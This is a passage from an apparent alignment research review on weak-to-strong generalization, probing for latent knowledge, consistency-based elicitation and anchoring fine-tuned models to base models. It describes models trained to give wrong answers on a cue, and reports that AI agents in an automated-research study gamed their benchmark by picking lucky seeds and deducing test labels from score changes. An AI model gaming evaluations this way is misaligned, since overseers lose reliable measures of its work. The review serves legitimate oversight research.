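In the most extreme experiment, every prompt included the weak model's answer, worded as the user's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. Even with a training loss that encourages confident disagreement, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The case is artificial because the student could copy the answer from the prompt, but a model that predicts human opinions well is in nearly the same position, since it can produce the likely human answer to any question. Results with small models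 as supervisors may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when people supply the labels.

### Reading answers from the activations

A student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may still represent the right answers internally. Burns and colleagues looked for these answers by training a linear probe with true labels on the final activations of base models. The probe averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of language tasks, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe, the probe reached 78%, which was noticeably better than the answers of a model fine-tuned on weak labels alone.

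Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the final activations, even though the model's own answers were worse than the probe's. Anchoring the model by averaging its parameters with the base model's might undo some of this internal improvement along with the copied mistakes. The improvement might also be smaller than it seems, because Burns and colleagues probed only the last layer, and fine-tuning could have moved information there from earlier layers without adding any. The probe also needed true labels, which nobody has for questions beyond human knowledge.

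Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked answers better than output probabilities did, also found facts that their models encoded but did not produce in any sampled answer. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to these lists, the probe scored it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. The share was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 0.01. A KL penalty would discourage the model from adopting such an answer just as strongly if its activations held no trace of it.

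These facts came from Wikidata, a public database, so they were not beyond human knowledge. The models were instruction-tuned and had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the gap could differ in base models or larger ones. Some of the hidden knowledge was available without a probe, because asking a model whether a proposed answer was true separated right answers from wrong ones better than its probability of producing them did. This largely explains why the gap was only 14% for Llama.

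The probe could also only select from answers it was given. Using it to choose among the 1,000 answers gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list, but only someone who already knows the correct answer can deliberately add it. For an open question, a probe like this could help to choose between hypotheses that people or models had already thought of, but it couldn't produce new ones.

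### Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

Researchers can tell whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output only if the two differ. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 models in which they do, by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each "quirky" model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

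The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. In Alice's prompts, a probe can succeed by detecting either the truth or what the model is about to output, so the setup is a small version of the two-reporters problem. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the ones used to train the probe. Probes on the middle layers generalized most reliably. A separate method that looked for unusual activations flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

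So the models still represented the right answer when they were about to give a wrong one, and a probe trained on easy questions could often find it. Mallen and colleagues point out that such a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human labels, as long as it makes different errors. Averaging sources helps under the same condition.

But the experiment is probably easier than the real problem. Fine-tuning supplied correct answers under Alice's name, and a model trained only on human labels gets no such reminder. To follow Bob's addition rule, the model also has to find the correct sum before it can change the first digit. Not every rule required the correct answer, since in a task about whether one sentence implied another, Bob only checked for words such as "not" and "never". People who hold a misconception usually haven't worked out the truth first,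 so a model could imitate them without representing the truth.

The fine-tuning method matters too. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of changes to the weights. This is a loose form of anchoring, and it may have helped preserve the right answers in the middle layers.

### Labels chosen for consistency

Probes need labels from somewhere, and human labels may point towards the human simulator. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without human labels entirely. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that the base model finds predictable from one another. The score for a set of labels D is

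$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log p_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where y_i is the label on example x_i, and α here sets the weight on predictability. Simple rules define the contradictions, for example that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, has the base model label it in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises and occasionally even if it falls. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the resulting labels.

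The results were close to those from training on the reference labels, although the same base models did little better than guessing when asked directly.

| Task | Base model asked directly | Trained on consistent labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
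| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

(Each reference label for the last task came from one person.) On the misconceptions task, an older method that searches the activations for a direction separating statements from their negations reached at most 63%. There, the base model's answers, taken together, revealed more than this unsupervised search of its internals.

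A set of answers can reveal something that single answers hide. For example, suppose a base model answers a set of questions like a typical forum user with probability 0.7 and like a specialist with probability 0.3. Each question has two possible answers. The forum user gives the common error 80% of the time, and the specialist gives the right answer 95% of the time. On any single question, the model gives the common error with probability 0.575. But over ten questions, all right answers are about 2.4 times as probable as all common errors, and over 20 questions they are about 13 times as probable. A KL penalty applied to each question separately would preserve the 0.575, while a search for consistent labels would tend to find the right answers.

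The method succeeds here because the specialist is more consistent than the forum user, not because the specialist is right. If the forum user were more consistent, the search would select the forum user's errors. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more general account, in which the search for coherence acts as a form of regularization towards the pretrained model. Its theorem guarantees improvement when the pretrained prior closely approximates the process that generates the data. Whether the prior does so for questions beyond human knowledge is disputed.

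### Guessing an author's gender

Most of these tasks can't distinguish a truthful reporter from a simulator of a well-informed human, because both would reject common misconceptions and catch mistakes in school mathematics. Wen and colleagues therefore added a task that people do poorly. The model had to say which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators had about 60% accuracy on 100 test pairs. The consistency method reached about 80%, the same as training on the true labels. Prompting the model with human labels, which were only 53.8% accurate on the 48 examples used, did not bring out the model's full ability.

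If the model had been predicting what a human reader would guess, it should have scored about 60%. Its higher score is evidence that a base model can hold usable knowledge beyond that of the people who would supervise it, and that a method based on the model's prior can bring that knowledge out. The human sample was small, but a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, this knowledge is pooled from many people. Bloggers know their own gender, and the web contains a lot of writing by people who state theirs. A model can learn from this how men and women tend to write, including patterns no individual reader has counted. Predicting an author's profile is also ordinary text prediction, and the profiles are mostly true. The task therefore doesn't show what happens when the text is consistently wrong, or when no text states the answer.

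Wen and colleagues also used their method to turn the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet into a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies during reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The reward models differed more. With 5,000 examples, the one trained on human labels was better on average, and on two difficult test sets it scored 66% while most of the others were close to guessing. Good labels apparently supplied something that consistency alone did not bring out.

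### When consistency selects the wrong concept

A consistency method can find only concepts that already stand out in the base model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its accuracy was no better than guessing. The model's prior doesn't connect a poem's quality with the sun, so the labels had to come from outside the model.

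Later work suggests that the good results partly reflect small training sets. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared simpler methods with training on correct labels. Their results held with about 2,000 training examples, as in the original study, but with about 30,000, models trained on correct labels improved more than those trained without them. The researchers suggest that larger fine-tuning runs teach a model something new, while consistency methods only draw out what it already has. They see no strong reason to expect these techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge, because the techniques may fail where a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong.

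Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this kind of failure in methods based on prompts and on probes, including some trained only on easy questions. One set of prompts offered two solutions to a mathematics problem and mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead changed most scores by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. An opinion in the prompt evidently affected the methods more than a difference in style did, which is a problem for attempts to avoid the human simulator.

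The methods failed more clearly on political statements. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the predictions of nearly all the methods still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes. Without the accuracy labels, a developer would have seen consistent answers and no sign that they matched political leaning better.

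The mix of training examples also mattered. When 99% or 100% of the computer commands in a training set were safe, most methods distinguished safe commands from malicious ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.75 or less. A probe trained on comparing numbers, an easy and unrelated task, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one. Training on easy questions can therefore help a probe identify the truth, but not reliably.

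Canavan and colleagues did not test everything that Wen and colleagues tried. They replaced the original consistency method with one that takes less compute, and they didn't fine-tune any models. The replacement had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work, but a full search followed by fine-tuning might handle some of these problems better.

They also mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed true answer. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and middling ones to the value judgments. Some methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none was much more confident about mathematics than about politics. If the same happens when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, such as the mass of an undetected planet, these methods would produce confident guesses, and a developer who trained on them would teach the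 model those guesses as facts.

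## Whether weaker labels overwrite what a model knew, and whether anchoring prevents it

Anchoring is useful only if fine-tuning on poor labels makes a model lose something it had, and a positive PGR can hide that loss. In an invented example, the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the base model 75%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 90%. The PGR is 33%, even though training lowered the model's accuracy by five points. Evidence of overwriting therefore has to come from comparisons with the base model or from accuracy measured during training.

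### What GPT-4 recovered from much weaker supervisors

The original weak-to-strong experiments, by Burns and colleagues, used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The experiments covered three kinds of task. The first was 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, where the model reads the moves of a game and gives the best next move. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred.

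On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019). A modified loss that rewards the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. With the smallest supervisor, the paper reports a recovery of about 25% before this change. In chess, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Larger students also recovered less than smaller ones. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% and hardly ever more than 20%.

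Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, so weak labels do not simply replace what a model knew. But these averages don't show whether the students were even better before training on the labels.

### Signs of damage

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the true labels often peaked and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once, which is one sign that the weak labels were overwriting what it knew. When the two were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. On reward modelling, the gain would have been about five points. Stopping at the peak isn't possible in practice, because finding it requires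 true labels.

Those figures roughly estimate what an anchor could achieve if it only prevented the late decline. They don't establish that the student lost anything from pretraining. A student may learn the task from the first few thousand labels and the supervisor's mistakes from the rest, in which case what it loses is something it learned during fine-tuning. The linear probes described earlier are also evidence against a deep loss of knowledge, since the right answers became easier to read from the activations after training on weak labels.

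The chess results allow a direct comparison with the base models. Pretraining had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so these models could already solve some puzzles when given only the moves. In some cases, students of much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had before any fine-tuning. This is the clearest sign of overwriting in the paper. An anchor should help in such cases, because the base model was better than the student trained on the labels. The training recipe may have made the damage worse, since the chess students made five passes through the labels without early stopping, compared with at most two for the language tasks.

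Correct labels can cause a similar problem if they cover only easy questions. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the right answers to chess puzzles rated below a cut-off, which ranged from 800 to 1300 on the scale used for players. The models improved on average, and often beat the base model on puzzles rated up to 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than the base model, or slightly worse. People who can label only the questions they understand are in a similar position. An anchor might prevent the slight loss on hard puzzles, but it couldn't make the model better at them. Results were more encouraging on the language tasks, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test.

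Prompting offers another comparison because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Burns and colleagues put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt and averaged the results over seven language tasks. For the largest student models, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the weak labels. Fine-tuning on thousands more labels from the same supervisor apparently helped little, or did about as much harm as good. Smaller models answered poorly when prompted, even with correctly labelled examples, so their direct answers would have made a poor anchor.

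### Rewarding the student's own answers

The loss that brought the PGR to nearly 80% has a similar purpose to anchoring. Burns and colleagues wanted to pull the student towards what the pretrained model already knew. Training moves the student towards this target:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{weak label} + \alpha \times \text{student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1}$$

The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers set the rounding threshold for each batch so that half of the batch counted as "yes", which suits tests where half of the answers are "yes".

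Suppose the weak label gives the truth a probability of 0.3 and the student currently gives it 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 rounds the student's 0.6 up to 1. With an α of 0.5, the target is then 0.65, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. If the base model also gave the truth 0.6, a KL penalty of equal weight, with the base model's probabilities as the first argument, would bring the student to 0.45, and it would switch to the wrong answer. The results differ because rounding sharpens the student's prediction. With rounding, no weak label can make the student switch answers once α reaches 0.5.

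The same arithmetic also preserves the student's mistakes. If the student gives the true answer a probability of 0.4, rounding turns this into 0, and the target becomes 0.15, which is worse than the label. The loss also uses the student's current predictions instead of a frozen base model's, and the labels have already influenced the student's predictions by the time α becomes large. The loss's success is therefore evidence that a student's beliefs can be worth protecting from its supervisor, but only indirect evidence that a KL penalty would help.

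This loss reduced the decline late in training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training at the best point would have added only about five points to the PGR, compared with 15 under the ordinary loss. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. However, the loss helped only on language tasks with large gaps, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

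### Remedies that brought little or nothing

Burns and colleagues also list methods that they tried briefly and mostly gave up. Several limit how much fine-tuning changes a model, so their failure might seem to count against anchoring:

- Low-rank updates (LoRA) brought no improvement at any setting that the researchers tried.
- Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no significant difference.
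- Training a new output layer on the frozen base model before fine-tuning all the layers is meant to avoid distorting what pretraining had built. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.
- A running average of the parameters over the course of training brought no improvement either.

None of these is a KL penalty to the base model or an interpolation with it. Weight decay normally pulls parameters towards zero rather than their pretrained values. LoRA limits the directions of change but not its size. A running average starts at the base model, but the base model's share of it shrinks quickly. If each step keeps 99% of the old average, the base model's parameters make up about 0.7% of it after 500 steps.

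The researchers did not fully tune any of these methods and say that some might still work. They add that restraining students could matter more when they copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily than these students did.

One method on the list set the target in proportion to the product of the weak model's and the student's probabilities. This consistently helped on two language tasks, though less than the confidence loss did. Using the geometric mean instead gave no extra benefit.

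The formula looks like the logarithmic pool from the theory of averaging, but it uses the student's current probabilities, which change during training. Suppose the weak label gives the true answer a probability of 0.3 and the student starts at 0.8. The product sets the target at 0.63. Once the student reaches that, the target falls to 0.42, and then to 0.24, so enough training on this one question would erase the original belief. With the geometric mean, the student would drift to the supervisor's 0.3. Using a frozen base model's probabilities instead would have kept the target at 0.63 for the product or 0.57 for the geometric mean. Real students saw each question only about twice, so the drift was probably modest, but neither the product nor the geometric mean holds a student to its pretrained beliefs as a KL penalty does.

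### What later studies tested

No one seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a model on a weak supervisor's labels with and without a KL penalty to the base model, or that interpolates such a fine-tuned model's parameters with the base model's. Recent evidence on both methods comes from training on ordinary labels.

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a vision-language model fine-tuned on bird photographs. Averaging the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters equally raised the score on a held-out set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3, while the score on the training task went from 91.1 to 91.5. In a second version of the model, the held-out score rose from 76.0 to 82.0. So fine-tuning had suppressed an ability without destroying it, and averaging restored much of it without reducing performance on the new task.

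*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) trained a model to find videos by the order of events in them. Adding a loss term to preserve the model's general search ability gave about the same balance between old and new skills as training without the term and interpolating afterwards, so the two approaches may be nearly interchangeable for preserving old skills. Neither study used labels containing a weaker model's mistakes, so they don't show whether an anchor would keep a model from learning those mistakes more than it keeps it from learning what the labels get right.

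Studies that did use weak labels have tried other ways of relying on the strong model. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the PGR, in per cent, for a strong model with 14 billion parameters on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning about a story (CosmosQA).

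| Training method | SciQ, GPT-2 labels | BoolQ, GPT-2 labels | CosmosQA, GPT-2 labels | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B labels | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B labels | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels alone | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Product of probabilities | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 |
| Reverse KL to the labels | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 |
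| Selective training | 65 | 15 | 35 | 71 | 41 | 45 |

Selective training did best in every column. The product loss, which comes closest to averaging both sources, helped in five of the six. On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, it left the student worse than its supervisor, at 61.0% against 64.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the student almost nothing in that case, so the product and confidence losses were probably reinforcing answers the student had little basis for. Both losses helped on BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B's labels.

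(The "reverse KL" in the table is not an anchor. It measures the distance between the student and the weak labels, in the opposite order from the usual loss. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, propose it because it gives less influence to labels about which the supervisor is unsure.)

Selection contributed much of the gain. Without the estimate of what the model knows, the PGR with Qwen-1.8B's labels fell from 71% to 63% on SciQ and from 45% to 21% on CosmosQA. But the model learned to make that estimate from a separate set of school science questions with true labels. The estimate carried over well to SciQ, where it ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time. On school mathematics problems the figure was 48%, no better than chance. A developer would have even less reason to trust the estimate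 on questions no human can answer.

Retraining a student on its own answers has worked less well. EleutherAI had the trained student relabel the training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, partly to keep the model closer to its prior beliefs. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement across 21 sets of language questions. The researchers note that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever pattern is most natural to it, even if it is unrelated to the task. Their students were already trained with low-rank updates and early stopping. The researchers suspect that ordinary weak-to-strong training was drawing out nearly everything the model knew, in which case anchoring could have preserved little more.

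Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, found that a second round of training made students worse. They attribute this to overconfidence, since the students got some questions wrong that the weak supervisor had got right. Mixing the supervisor's labels with the student's was better than using the student's alone, but no better than using the supervisor's alone. This is a reason to be cautious about trusting a student's own beliefs, but these students had already learned from weak labels, so their beliefs were no longer those of the base model.

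Removing bad labels may work better than limiting their influence. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B to supervise Llama 3 70B on school mathematics. The student recovered only 7% of the gap, so it barely outperformed its supervisor. They then sampled ten answers from the supervisor to each question and kept only the questions on which most of the answers agreed. The PGR rose to 99%, though the whole gap was less than six points of accuracy, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Having the student relabel the discarded questions raised the PGR to 121%, which means it outperformed the ceiling model.

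Like averaging, the filter removes scattered mistakes but would keep a common misconception. It also discards hard questions first. On a harder mathematics test, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. The filter might leave hardly any training data on questions beyond human knowledge.

### Methods found by AI agents

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Anthropic, gave the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested training methods for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a base model with four billion on judging which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two of the human researchers, who had spent seven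 days tuning four earlier methods.

One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, is close to anchoring. It prompts the frozen base model to compare the two replies, using several wordings and both orders, and takes the average as a prior. It then estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on each kind of example, and combines label and prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose the base model gives reply A a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the odds on A fall from 4 to 2.7, which is a probability of 0.73. If it is right 90% of the time, A's probability falls to 0.31. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and the procedure then repeats twice with the student's predictions as an additional source.

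A KL penalty gives the base model the same weight on every question, while this method gives it more weight where the labels seem poor. That should be an advantage, since a single fixed weight would be too high for some questions and too low for others. But the method has no true labels, so it infers the supervisor's reliability largely from how well the labels fit the base model's beliefs. A confident mistake in the base model could therefore make correct labels look unreliable.

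The score also doesn't isolate the value of the prior. Another method reached 0.68 without using the base model's answers, by training first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about and then on all of them, with smaller steps. A method that reached 0.93 relied on a direction in the model's activations and on consistent answers when the two replies swapped places.

All of these scores also call for caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues say this in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Some agents picked lucky random seeds, or worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and watching the score. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best one also worked on checking mathematics and computer code. The other, which relied heavily on the base model's direct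 answers, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those answers were much weaker.

Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked for those preferences badly, because they allowed only a single-token answer, "A" or "B". In both disappointing cases, the base model's direct answers contained too little to preserve, although better questions might have drawn out more.

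### What carries over to questions nobody can answer

Humans know the answers to nearly all the questions in these studies. Burns and colleagues warn about pretraining leakage, for example from forum discussions of simple science questions like those in SciQ. They conjecture that leakage inflates the results of prompting even more than those of fine-tuning, because prompts work best when the task is familiar to the model. Leakage should also inflate the results of anchoring to the base model's direct answers, since it gives the model good beliefs to preserve.

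Their main results loosely fit the warning. PGR was highest on language tasks, which resemble much of the web, and lower on chess puzzles, where the pretraining games recorded the moves people played rather than the best ones. It was lowest on reward modelling, where the labels were private judgments about chatbot replies. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and label noise, so leaked answers may not explain the pattern.

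Burns and colleagues reply in part with their image experiment, which used AlexNet as the supervisor. The students were classifiers built on vision models called DINO, which had learned from photographs without category labels. The researchers froze each vision model and trained only a new output layer on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs.

| Student's vision model | AlexNet | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with true labels | PGR |
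|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

These models were pretrained without category labels, so the students can't have been repeating labels from pretraining. They had learned to distinguish kinds of object using only the photographs, and AlexNet's labels supplied the names. This is good evidence that a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that isn't stated in any training example.

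This result is weaker evidence about knowledge that humans lack. People can name the objects in these photographs, and they chose the categories because they can see the differences. A photograph also records an object whether or not the photographer understands it, while most text records what its author believed. The result applies best to text that records things its authors may not have understood, such as Tycho Brahe's tables or thousands of reports of sleepless nights, where a model could learn a pattern that nobody has named. It gives little reason to expect a model to know a theorem several steps away from anything in the text, and no reason to expect it to know about an undetected planet.

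The experiment also can't show whether anchoring prevents overwriting. Freezing the vision model protected everything it had learned, and the researchers didn't compare this with fine-tuning the whole network on AlexNet's labels. A KL penalty would have had no earlier predictions to anchor to, because before fine-tuning these models' knowledge was entirely in their internal features and they gave no probabilities for the categories.
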